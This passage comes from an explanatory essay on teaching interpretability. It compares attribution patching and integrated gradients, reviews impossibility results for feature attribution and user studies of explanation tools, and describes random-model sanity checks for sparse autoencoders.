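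Zhang and Wang compared attribution patching with integrated gradients along each attention head's own path and with a correction that adds the second-order term ½ δᵀHδ at each of several steps. The table gives the average error on the five heads with the largest true effects, as a share of the range of true effects.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | Integrated gradients, 10 steps | Second-order correction, 5 steps |
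|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, indirect objects | 18.07% | 3.30% | 2.97% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, indirect objects | 14.80% | 3.16% | 2.94% |
| Pythia-410M, indirect objects | 22.34% | 17.26% | 18.03% |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.71% | 40.57% | 40.66% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect objects | 19.78% | Too expensive | 3.54% |

The large errors that remain for Pythia and Gemma are puzzling, because integrated gradients along a head's own path should approach the true patching effect as the number of steps grows. For Pythia, the error was 17.26% with 10 steps and about 18.5% with 35, so too few steps can't be the main cause. A student who knew about completeness would have good reason to check the code or how the true effects were measured.

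The choice of metric may also have made attribution patching look worse. Zhang and Wang measured the log-probability of the correct word. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that log-probabilities can saturate, while most patching effects are linear in the logits.

In the saturation example, a single second-order correction leaves the estimate at 0 because the second derivative at h = 2 is also 0. Zhang and Wang assume a smooth function, which excludes this example because it has a sharp corner, and they flag any component whose first estimate is exactly 0. Using five smaller steps gives an estimate of −0.8. If only a few heads are flagged, though, patching them directly would be exact and would probably take less compute.

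### What a complete score leaves open

Completeness makes integrated gradients good at estimating patches but unreliable for predicting what happens if a feature changes slightly. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved this unreliability for every attribution method that is both complete and linear. A method is complete, as before, if its scores add up to the change in output from the baseline, which can now be an average over many inputs. It is linear if, when a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, every feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone. Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties.

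Three models with a single feature show the problem:

p(x) = 0.5 + |x − 0.5|

q(x) = 1.5 − |x − 0.5|

r(x) = x

For a model f with one feature, input x = 1 and baseline 0, completeness fixes the score at f(1) − f(0). The models p and q equal 1 at both points, so each gets a score of 0. Yet a small increase in x raises p and lowers q. If the output were the chance of getting a loan, applicants assessed by p and q would need opposite advice. The model r gets a score of 1, although it is identical to p for every x above 0.5. So neither a model's score nor its behaviour near the input determines the other.

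The theorem applies to any two candidate behaviours within a chosen distance of the feature's current value, such as "rising" and "falling". A user looks only at the attribution scores and decides between them. Let specificity be the guaranteed chance of accepting the first behaviour when it is true, and sensitivity the guaranteed chance of accepting the second when that is true. Then

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

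A coin flip reaches this limit with 0.5 for each. The proof constructs one model for each behaviour near the input, then changes both models farther from the input until their scores match.

This requires that the feature can take values throughout an interval around its current value, and that the baseline puts some weight outside the neighbourhood the user cares about. In the example, the baseline of 0 lies well outside a small neighbourhood of 1. The class of possible models must also be rich enough to combine any candidate behaviour near the input with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. Reasonably large ReLU networks can do this, but linear models can't, and attribution works correctly on them.

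"Guaranteed" refers to the worst model in the class, so the theorem doesn't imply that SHAP is wrong about half of all trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also studied average performance. They proved that for the simple functions axⁿ − x with a drawn at random, a complete and linear score has the wrong sign between 25% and 50% of the time, under certain conditions on the baseline. They then tested SHAP and integrated gradients on networks trained on five tabular and three image datasets, and both methods were close to random guessing in almost all the tests.

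LIME falls outside the theorem because its scores don't have to add up, as the two-feature example showed. LIME and plain gradients did much better than guessing on some of the tabular tasks, though not on images. Plain gradients are also provably reliable for small enough changes. As a remedy, Bilodeau and colleagues propose testing the model directly by changing the feature and running the model again. They estimate that checking ten features with a strong guarantee would take roughly 20,000 runs.

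The theorem doesn't undermine the use of integrated gradients to estimate the effect of a patch. If x in the function p were a hidden unit, replacing its value of 1 with 0 would leave the output unchanged, as the score of 0 implies. But the score wouldn't show that the unit was irrelevant to steering, because increasing the unit slightly would raise the output. Safety students who want to steer models need to distinguish the effect of a patch from the effect of a small change.

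Other proofs concern correlated features. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no feature ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once when features are collinear. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) shows that scoring features separately can fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and proposes scoring groups of features instead.

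### Transformers and additive scores

In *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models*, Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues (2024) prove that a transformer can't represent an additive model, apart from trivial cases. An additive model gives each token a weight and adds the weights up. The result seems to rule out LIME and SHAP for language models altogether.

The proof uses texts that repeat one word. If "good" has a weight of 1, an additive model should output 1 for "good", 2 for "good good" and 3 for "good good good". Attention weights always sum to 1, so an attention head takes an average of the words' vectors. The average of identical vectors is the same however many there are, so the transformer gives the same output for all three texts. The argument also holds for transformers with several layers.

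The proof is narrower than the paper's title suggests, covering only transformers without positional embeddings, the signals that mark each token's place in the text. It concerns an exact match on every sequence up to the maximum length, and it excludes constant functions and functions that depend only on the first token. For models with positional embeddings, Leemann and colleagues rely on experiments and on an argument that networks of reasonable size couldn't learn the necessary correction. They trained BERT, DistilBERT and GPT-2 on artificial data with additive weights, and the models' outputs barely changed as a word was repeated.

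An additive model can still fit well near one particular text, which is all LIME is meant to do. Shapley values don't require the model being explained to be additive. The function x1 + x1·x2 isn't additive, yet its Shapley values are a good way to divide the total. In a test that deleted words in order of importance, SHAP tied for the best average result with one version of the method that Leemann and colleagues proposed as a replacement.

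That replacement, SLALOM, gives each token a value v and an importance s:

F = Σ αᵢ vᵢ, with αᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

A word can then have a strong effect alone but lose most of it next to more important words. When Leemann and colleagues removed up to ten random words, SLALOM predicted the new outputs with up to 70% less error than the next-best method. This is good evidence that one score per word leaves out useful information about a transformer, but not that such scores are worthless.

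### One network, many mechanistic explanations

Looking inside a network doesn't guarantee a unique explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained tiny networks to compute logic functions and exhaustively listed possible explanations. One network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. XOR can be built from simpler logic gates in several ways. For example, a network could check that at least one input is true but not both, or it could check for "first but not second" and "second but not first".

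Méloux and colleagues deleted parts of the network and found 85 different circuits that still computed XOR perfectly. They then matched logic gates to each neuron's activations and found an average of 536 consistent interpretations per circuit. Working in the other direction, they started from two candidate algorithms and searched for places in the network that behaved like the algorithms' intermediate steps when patched. Both algorithms passed this test perfectly, and the search found 159 possible placements across the two.

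The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons. Training a network on several logic functions at once reduced the number, but only up to four functions. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that these are counterexamples in small networks, not a theorem about language models. Their circuits also only had to give the right answers on the XOR data. A stricter test, such as requiring a circuit to account for the parts it leaves out, might reject many of them. Hanna and colleagues expect a circuit that is faithful and has no missing components to be relatively unique, but found this hard to test.

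Bilodeau and colleagues showed that many models can share one attribution score. Méloux and colleagues found the opposite ambiguity, in which many explanations fit one model. Either could mislead an auditor. If one valid circuit contained a unit that seemed to track deception and another valid circuit did not, the auditor would need a further experiment before trusting the first. For some purposes the choice may not matter, since two explanations that correctly predict the results of the same interventions can be equally useful.

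### What students need before patching

Little of this mathematics requires LIME or SHAP. Students need derivatives and an understanding of activation patching to learn attribution patching, so a teacher can introduce it once they have patched a few activations and seen how long it takes. The teacher can then present the saturation example and introduce integrated gradients by averaging the gradient, without a separate unit on attribution. Students can check every number against a real patch, which is harder with a saliency map.

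The limits are just as accessible. The example with p, q and r takes a sketch of three lines, and the theorem behind it uses completeness and linearity but not the order in which features are added. Students can follow the repetition argument once they know that attention weights sum to 1. The XOR results need only truth tables and the idea of a circuit. A short description of LIME and SHAP would be enough to help students see why Bilodeau and Leemann cared about these questions.

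COAR and Neuron Shapley are the clearest exceptions, because they directly reuse LIME's regression and Shapley values, respectively. A course that covered them would have to teach those ideas at some point, but it could apply them to model components from the start.

Students who have worked through integrated gradients by hand would still have an advantage, because they should notice when a formula leaves out the baseline. *Wired for Overconfidence* and *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* both write the basic EAP score as the activation times its gradient, without subtracting the corrupted activation. This is correct, up to sign, only if the corrupted activation is 0. With a clean activation of 2, a corrupted activation of 1.9 and a gradient of 3, the estimated patching effect is −0.3, but the shortened formula gives 6.

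However, this advantage comes from gradient methods. LIME and Kernel SHAP never take a derivative of the model, so a unit limited to them would not help students derive attribution patching. A teacher who wants attribution to prepare students for patching should start with gradient times input and integrated gradients, as Stanford's CS221M does.

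## Studies of people who use explanations

Another objection to teaching attribution first is that students may learn to read explanations carelessly and later read probes and circuits the same way. Four habits would be especially damaging in safety research:

- **Trusting a plausible picture:** accepting an explanation because it looks sensible, without asking whether a broken model would have produced an equally sensible one.
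- **Reading a score as a cause:** treating a feature's contribution to a prediction as a fact about the world. If a model predicts higher incomes for married people, being married raises the prediction, but it may not raise anyone's income.
- **Stopping at one method:** running SHAP, for example, and never comparing the result with another method or an experiment on the model.
- **Choosing the method that agrees with one's guess:** trying several methods and keeping the one that gives the expected answer.

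User studies provide fairly good evidence of the first habit, some revealing quotations about the second, and very little about the other two.

### Data scientists and a planted error

Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company examine a model that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. Five used SHAP, and the other six used a generalised additive model (GAM). A GAM adds up a separate curve for each feature, so its charts show what the model actually computes. The researchers had planted several faults in the data. For example, they changed the age of a tenth of the high earners to 38, the average age, to imitate missing values that had been badly filled in. The model's predictions then spiked at 38.

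Only four of the 11 participants showed any suspicion about this. One GAM user said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." A SHAP user ran a statistical test on the data as a second check and was reassured when it agreed with SHAP. But both results came from the same corrupted ages, and a second method helps only if it doesn't share the first one's source of error.

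On average, participants found 2.5 of the six problems in the exercise but rated their understanding of the charts 5.6 out of 7.

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine learning experience, using the same data and tools. About half saw scrambled charts, in which the least important features appeared to be the most important. These people had less confidence in the model than the other participants, but about as much confidence in the explanations, and they were no less willing to deploy the model. About two-thirds of all participants gave the model a high rating for deployment. One person who had seen a scrambled chart still interpreted it as a story about a married college graduate with a full-time job.

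Another participant praised the model for "correctly" predicting higher incomes for widowed people, who are more likely to inherit assets. A SHAP score describes the model, so it can't show that inheritance explains their incomes. The participant clearly read the score as evidence of a cause, but a few quotations don't show how common this mistake is.

Each participant had only one tool, so the study couldn't test whether people choose to stop at one method, or whether they pick the method that suits them. The Edinburgh course gives a more hopeful sign on the first question, since most of its students used more methods than the project required.

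### Faults in the method

This kind of misuse has three possible causes. The method may mislead even people who read it correctly, people may have been poorly trained in it, or people may tend to trust any display that looks informative. All three can be true at once, but they have different consequences for a course.

The best evidence against the methods comes from Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for deployment. Some of the classifiers relied on a planted signal unrelated to the dog. They warned one of the two groups of participants about such signals. The table gives the median ratings, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

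| Explanation shown | Sound model, no warning | Flawed model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Flawed model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

TCAV, which is on BlueDot's optional reading list, measures how sensitive a prediction is to a human concept. Only people who had both TCAV and a warning clearly rejected the flawed model. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods helped people find a flaw they didn't already suspect.

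The medians are slightly more favorable to the methods. Among people who received no warning, those who saw SmoothGrad or TCAV gave the flawed model a median rating one point below the sound one, while those who saw no explanation gave both the same median rating. So the explanations may have made people slightly more cautious, the opposite of what we would expect if they encouraged bad habits. Still, a median on a five-point scale is a crude measure, and a rating of 3 would not stop a deployment.

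Adebayo and colleagues also compared SmoothGrad's maps with an ideal map that highlighted only a planted tag, using a similarity score on which identical images get 1. For dog photographs containing the tag, the average similarity was 0.76 when the model relied on the tag and 0.73 when it didn't. A highlighted tag was therefore almost no evidence that the model used it, and better training in reading the maps could not have fixed this, SmoothGrad's main problem.

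*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more optimistic. It argues that some post-hoc methods may reveal unknown spurious correlations, and it proposes a way to compare all types of explanation on this task. A good score would show that an explanation contains a useful signal, but not that people notice it.

LIME can also mislead a careful reader. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) tested whether explanations help people predict a model's behaviour. In one example, a model judged this film review to be positive: "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events." LIME gave five of the words weights below 0.04, compared with a baseline of 0.91. A reader who understood these weights perfectly would probably have expected the prediction to stay positive if those words changed, but it flipped to negative when Hase and Bansal changed three of them.

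### Poor training

Hase and Bansal's study used 32 undergraduates, who were better prepared than most participants. All had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics, and they received training and took a screening test, which two failed. In one version, students studied 16 examples of a model's predictions and predicted its output on new inputs, then studied the same examples with explanations and repeated their predictions. In the other, they saw a prediction and predicted whether a small change to the input would alter it, first without an explanation and then with one. Half the model's predictions were wrong, so students couldn't succeed by simply giving the right label.

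LIME raised accuracy by 11.3 percentage points on the income data, with a margin of error of 8.8 points, and by 1.0 point on film reviews, with a margin of 9.6. These margins are too wide to establish that LIME works better on tables than on text. The income result is the only clear one among ten combinations of method and data. If none of the methods worked and the ten comparisons were independent, there would still be about a 13% chance of at least one result this strong.

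Students were poor judges of which explanations helped them. On the income data, they gave a combination of four methods an average rating of 5.1 out of 7, second only to LIME, but it raised their accuracy by 0.3 points. When students had to predict the effect of changing an input, Hase and Bansal found no evidence that higher ratings went with better predictions. Asking students in a course whether an explanation helped them may therefore reveal little about whether it did. The result for the combination also suggests that showing students more methods is not enough to fix the problem of stopping at one.

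Much of the misuse in the 2020 survey looks like a training problem. Participants had access to a tutorial, yet only 5.6% could accurately explain what the score axis measured in a chart of a single prediction, and 55% didn't understand it at all. People with more machine learning experience read the charts more accurately and were less willing to deploy the model. But they had chosen to gain that experience, so the difference might come from something other than what they had learned.

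None of these studies randomly assigned people to a good or a bad course in attribution. Poor training is therefore the least tested of the three explanations, although teachers can do more about it than about the other two.

### A general tendency

If people misread even a simple model whose workings are fully visible, the classical methods can't be the only problem. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with a total of 3,800 members of the public. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear regression. Some could see its coefficients, while others saw only its predictions. Everyone saw the same apartments and predicted prices, apart from one unusual apartment.

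The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it badly overpriced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. People who could see the model's coefficients had the information to spot this mistake, but in three of the four experiments their estimates stayed closer to the inflated price than those of people who couldn't. In the other experiment, participants wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model, and seeing the coefficients did not have this effect.

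Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the visible coefficients distracted people from the odd apartment. In the last experiment, they showed some participants a message pointing out the apartment's unusual mix of rooms, and the harm from the coefficients disappeared. For an even stranger apartment, a difference in the same direction remained, but it could have been due to chance.

The coefficients were the model itself, so the explanation was faithful. One sentence of advice was also enough to help, without any further training in regression. Both facts suggest that the problem was limited attention. Even people who saw only a predicted price overestimated the prices of the unusual apartments compared with people who had no model, so the prediction alone was enough to skew their judgement.

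Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Gone Bad*, found a similar pattern among 119 machine learning practitioners. Participants answered five multiple-choice questions about the income data and a model trained on it. One group had no interpretability tool and had to write or find code for any explanation it wanted. The others had SHAP charts, GAM charts or one of two interactive dashboards.

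| Tool | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59% | 19.7 minutes |
| GAM charts | 44% | 3.9 minutes |
| SHAP charts | 42% | 4.6 minutes |
| Dashboard for a GAM | 41% | 3.3 minutes |
| Dashboard with SHAP | 42% | 4.6 minutes |

The GAM groups did about as badly as the SHAP groups, which again suggests that post-hoc approximation wasn't the main cause. Kaur and colleagues conclude that people settle for an answer that seems good enough once a tool offers one.

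The data also fit the possibility that participants in the SHAP group were guessing. Each question had five options, of which two counted as correct, two were wrong but designed to look plausible, and one was plainly wrong. The group gave 53 correct answers, 48 plausible wrong ones and 24 plainly wrong ones, while random choices would give about 50, 50 and 25. The charts may have misled these participants, or the participants may have hardly looked at them.

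The group without a tool also had some explanations. Its members received code for overall feature importance, and the hint for one question contained the chart that the other groups saw automatically. They had to work for these explanations, which may be why they did better. If so, a course should have students compute attributions themselves, as Stanford's CS329T did with LIME, rather than read finished charts.

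The next table shows what each study varied at random, which determines what it can say about the causes of misuse.

| Study | Varied at random | The method | Training in it | A general tendency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaur and colleagues, 2020 survey | SHAP or GAM; real or scrambled charts | Partly, because the models also differed | Only correlations with experience | Suggestive, with no group lacking a tool |
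| Hase and Bansal | Explanation method and type of data | Yes, but imprecisely | No | No |
| Adebayo and colleagues | Explanation method; warning or none | Yes | Only the effect of a warning | No |
| Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues | Visible or hidden coefficients; message or none | Rules out unfaithful explanations as the cause | Only the effect of a message | Yes, for attention |
| Kaur and colleagues, 2024 | No tool or one of four | Partly | Only correlations with experience | Yes, but mixed up with effort |

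### From misuse to inherited habits

None of these studies taught people attribution before mechanistic methods and then checked for the same mistakes. Hase and Bansal's experiment came closest, with ten students taking a second test that used a different method and dataset. But Hase and Bansal counted those results with the rest, and ten students would be too few to measure what carried over. Most participants in the other studies had a short introduction or tutorial, which is very different from weeks of coursework on how explanations fail.

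The claim that students inherit bad habits from attribution is therefore an inference, and it depends on which explanation for misuse is right. If the problem is that SmoothGrad can highlight a tag the model ignores, it ends when students stop using SmoothGrad. If the problem is poor training, teachers should improve the training, whatever they teach first. If people tend to trust any neat display, students who start with sparse autoencoders will believe a tidy description of a feature just as readily. The order of topics would then matter only if practice with attribution strengthened that trust more than practice with mechanistic tools does.

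Northeastern could test this directly by splitting its teams between the two orders and giving every team a sparse autoencoder feature with a plausible but false label. The teacher would count how many students in each group tested the label before relying on it. To study the habit of choosing a convenient method, the teacher could have students write down what they expect to find, offer them several methods, and record which results they report.

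## The same tests applied to mechanistic methods

One argument for teaching attribution first is that researchers who never learn how the older methods failed will make the same mistakes with new ones. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) look like an example. In 2018, the randomisation tests showed that a convincing saliency map can come from a network with random weights, and in 2025 researchers at the University of Bristol found the same of SAE features. But another team had already compared SAEs on trained and random models in 2023, which weakens the example.

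### Randomised language models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, cite the 2018 paper as the precedent for their test. They used Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The experiment had five steps:

1. Make randomised copies of each model. One copy has random numbers in every weight matrix, with the same mean and variance as the trained weights. Another keeps the trained embeddings and randomises the rest. A third uses the weights the model had before training began.
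2. Make a control from the trained model by giving each token a fresh random embedding every time it appears, so that no word has a consistent representation.
3. Train SAEs on the activations of different layers in every version, with 32 features active at a time.
4. Sample 100 features from each SAE and have a language model describe each one from the texts that activate it most.
5. Show the language model more texts with some tokens marked, and have it judge from the description whether the marks show where the feature is active.

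At the largest size, the scores for the trained model and its randomised copies overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. In the smallest models, the randomised copies did relatively worse.

A feature from layer 12 of the untrained 6.9-billion-parameter model shows how a random network can score well. It was active on the word "trainers" in separate texts about tennis coaches, medical simulators and Asics shoes. Its activity is easy to predict because it depends on the word, regardless of meaning.

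A random network can produce such a feature because its weights, though random, stay fixed. "Trainers" always enters as the same vector, so it tends to come out as a similar vector each time, which an SAE can pick out. The control breaks this link between token and vector. Gradient times input had a similar problem in the saliency tests, where the structure of the input remained visible whatever the weights were. Heap and colleagues also consider whether random layers add sparse structure of their own. Their small-scale simulations gave some support to both explanations.

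The trained models did differ from the randomised copies in how widely each feature's activity spread over different tokens, which Heap and colleagues measured using entropy. A feature that is active only on "trainers" has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that is equally active on four tokens has an entropy of 2 bits. In trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, so features in later layers were less tied to single tokens. In the randomised copies, entropy was mostly lower and did not rise in this way.

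The control's features also had high entropy, but nobody could describe them well, so high entropy alone isn't evidence of an abstract concept. Unlike the control, the trained 6.9-billion-parameter model had some features that were both spread over many tokens and easy to describe. An average score doesn't separate those features from the single-token ones.

An earlier version of the paper was titled *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. The new title moves the criticism from SAEs to the metrics, which fits the evidence better. Heap and colleagues say they do not claim that SAEs fail to capture what training adds.

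### SAEs with frozen parts

Heap and colleagues randomised the language model. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and randomised parts of the SAE instead. They also tested SAEs on artificial data for which they knew the right answer:

1. Draw 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions. These are the true features.
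2. Build each data point by switching on about 20 of the features, giving each a random strength and adding them up.
3. Train an SAE with 3,200 features and a target of 20 active ones, so that its settings match the data.
4. For each true direction, find the closest direction in the SAE and measure how well the two align.

When all the true features were equally common, three of the four SAE architectures explained about 67% of the variance in the data but recovered almost none of the features. BatchTopK, one of the three, closely matched only 3 of the 3,200 features. The fourth architecture, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of features for every input, recovered 99.9% of them.

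Korznikov and colleagues then made some features far more common than others, as in real models. All four architectures explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the true features, and the other three recovered 7–9%, almost all of them among the most common. In this experiment, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all activations. An SAE can therefore reconstruct the data fairly well while missing most of the features.

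For the second design, Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on activations from two language models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B. An SAE has an encoder, which decides when each feature is active, and a decoder, which holds the direction each feature adds to the reconstruction. They compared fully trained SAEs with three restricted versions:

- **Frozen decoder:** the directions stay at their random starting values, and the encoder learns to use them.
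- **Soft-frozen decoder:** the directions can move, but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting values.
- **Frozen encoder:** the patterns that activate each feature stay random, apart from a threshold, and the decoder learns.

The restricted versions nearly matched the trained SAEs on three measures. They scored 0.87 against 0.90 on interpretability, as judged by a language model, and 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing, which here means predicting a concept from the single most informative feature. On causal editing, they scored 0.73 against 0.72. In the editing test, the researcher changes SAE features to make the model, for example, place Paris in Japan but still say that Parisians speak French. The score averages success at changing the target fact and success at keeping the other facts the same.

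These figures come from different restricted versions. The table shows the averages over three runs for BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B.

| Version | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

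No single restricted version matched the trained SAE on every measure. Across both language models, the trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. The restricted versions can fairly be described as nearly as good on some measures, but these results don't support the claim that trained SAEs are no better than random.

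The editing score also has a high baseline, because an edit that does nothing gets 0 for changing the target fact and 1 for preserving the others, an average of 0.5. One frozen SAE for Llama-3-8B explained none of the variance and did no better than chance at probing, yet it scored 0.485 for editing, compared with 0.527 for the trained SAE. Students who knew only that the score runs from 0 to 1 might think the frozen SAE was about half successful at editing.

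Training can still shape the soft-frozen decoder substantially. A direction that keeps a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its random start can also reach 0.6 with a direction that training favours, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a random start has almost no chance of having a similarity of at least 0.8 with any given meaningful direction, but training can still raise the similarity to 0.6. Raising the minimum similarity to the random start from 0.8 to 0.95 reduces that maximum to 0.31. This lowered the editing score only from 0.728 to 0.681, so movement towards favoured directions may not explain much of the result.

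### A patch that works for the wrong reason

Activation patching can also be misleading. Researchers sometimes patch only one direction in a layer's activations, hoping to show that the model stores a feature there. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that such a patch can change the output as if the feature had changed, but do so by activating a pathway that is normally dormant.

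Three hidden units are enough to reproduce the problem. Suppose a network receives x, sets its units to (x, x, 0) and outputs

y = h1 + 2·h3

The first unit carries x to the output. The second also contains x but has no effect on the output. The third would affect the output if it changed, but it is always 0. When x = 0, the units are (0, 0, 0) and y = 0. When x = 1, they are (1, 1, 0) and y = 1.

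Patching the value from the second run into the first, along the direction halfway between h2 and h3, changes the units to (0, ½, ½) and the output to 2 × ½ = 1, exactly as if x had changed. A researcher could easily conclude that the network uses this direction to represent x, although it uses h1, which the patch did not change. Patching h2 and h3 separately exposes the mistake, because neither patch changes the output.

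The units never take the values (0, ½, ½) in a normal run. Deleted pixels and LIME's altered inputs caused trouble for the same reason, because they gave the model something it would not normally receive. Someone who had studied those failures might well have suspected the patch, which is probably the best case for the historical argument. However, Makelov and Lange both gave their affiliation as SERI MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, so people trained in the alignment community found this illusion themselves. They also say that patching a direction is not useless, but that researchers need further evidence.

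### Comparisons with simpler methods

Comparing an SAE with a random model tests whether the SAE's scores reflect anything the model learned. Testing whether the SAE is worth using requires a separate comparison with a simpler method.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, from Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, reported such a comparison in March 2025. They tested whether SAEs help detect harmful intent in users' prompts that differ from the training examples. Linear probes did better and used little compute. Partly because of this result, the team deprioritized fundamental SAE research for the time being.

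In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) also tried using SAEs to find spurious correlations and poor-quality data. The SAEs initially seemed promising, but simple methods achieved similar results. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post about the same work, they say that promising results repeatedly fooled them until they looked hard for a strong baseline, and they admit that they "really wanted SAEs to win".

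Whether SAEs are useful for steering is still in dispute. Simple baselines did better than SAEs on the AxBench benchmark. *Methodological Disaster Zone*, a page from Stanford, points to a reply arguing that SAEs can outperform such baselines.

### Repairs in 2026

Some newer work tries to fix SAEs. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (Huang, Jiang et al., 2026) studies why features stop being active when someone rephrases a text. A TopK SAE keeps only the k features with the highest scores. If k is 2 and the top three scores are 5, 3.01 and 3.00, a small change in wording can push the third feature above the second, which then stops being active.

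In their experiments on GPT-2, raising k from 32 to 128 improved reconstruction, but a rare feature's chance of surviving a paraphrase fell from 64.5% to 49.7%. Adding a training objective that keeps active features ranked above their closest competitors raised the survival rate on new texts by 8.83 percentage points. But stability alone can't show that a feature reflects what the model learned, because the "trainers" feature from the untrained network might also survive any paraphrase that kept the word.

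In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin audited SAEBench, the standard set of tests for SAEs. Chanin measured how much the scores vary across repeated tests of the same SAE, whether they track the right answer on synthetic data, and whether they distinguish between stages of training. Two of the metrics failed more than one of these checks, and Chanin advises against using them. The others were noisier than researchers had assumed.

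*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that an SAE can score well on such tests even if another training run would not reproduce its features. The scores also changed little with much less training data. In one comparison, SAEs with the smallest data budget scored 0.719 on single-feature probing, while the baseline with the largest budget scored 0.735. Researchers who rely on these scores could therefore miss a large difference in how two SAEs were trained.

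### A comparison from 2023

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) ran an SAE on a random model before Heap and colleagues did. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, an early Anthropic paper on SAEs, they trained one SAE on a one-layer transformer and another on a copy whose weights they had shuffled within each matrix, to find out whether SAE features describe the model or only the data.

Many features from the shuffled model responded to single tokens, such as "span" or "file". Bricken and colleagues could not make much sense of the rest. A human rater who did not know which features came from which model also found the trained model's features easier to interpret.

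The automated scores gave the opposite result. Features from the shuffled model had a higher median score than those from the trained model, which Bricken and colleagues traced to the single-token features. Among the other features, those from the trained model scored higher. Bricken and colleagues had therefore described, in a 2023 appendix, the problem that Heap and colleagues later found in larger models and a likely reason for it.

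Heap and colleagues describe the earlier result differently, saying that automated scores distinguished effectively between the trained and random one-layer models. If they overlooked the appendix, they missed two-year-old work from their own field, so a unit on LIME and SHAP would not have covered it.

Bricken and colleagues also had a language model predict, from a feature's description, which next words the feature makes more likely. Its median accuracy was 74% for features from the trained model and 50%, no better than guessing, for features from the shuffled one. The part of the network that turns features into next words plays no role in training the SAE, so this test shows whether the network uses a feature in a way that fits its description.

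In *Can Somebody ELI5 How Much I Should Update*, an online discussion of the first version of the paper by Heap and colleagues, one commenter pointed out that people had been training SAEs on random weights since 2023. The commenter attributed the similar scores to single-token features, but still considered the new experiments a valid contribution because they covered many more layers than the 2023 comparison.

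Researchers who study probes had used random networks even earlier. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) cites work from 2018 and 2019 in which probes recovered information from randomised embeddings with high accuracy. The title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found apparent responses because they had not corrected for the number of tests. With 200 independent tests at the usual 5% threshold, about 10 will look significant by chance.

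### Ignorance, incentives or scale

Researchers tried the random-model check on SAEs in 2023, the same year that Cunningham and colleagues published their work on language models. The seven-year gap between the saliency tests and the Bristol paper therefore overstates how long researchers took to apply the check to SAEs. Routine use of the check across larger models and many layers came later.

Ignorance can explain only part of this. Individual researchers may not have known about the check, but the field did not have to rediscover it from the saliency literature. Korznikov and colleagues use almost the same title as the 2018 paper but do not cite it. They do cite Heap and colleagues, who cite the 2018 paper, so the idea may have reached them indirectly. Knowledge of the check can spread without everyone studying saliency maps.

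Incentives are a plausible cause, though the evidence is thin. A researcher with a new SAE architecture can show progress by beating older SAEs on a benchmark. Adding a random baseline can only make the result look less impressive. The admission about wanting SAEs to win fits this account, though it also shows that researchers can publish results they didn't hope for.

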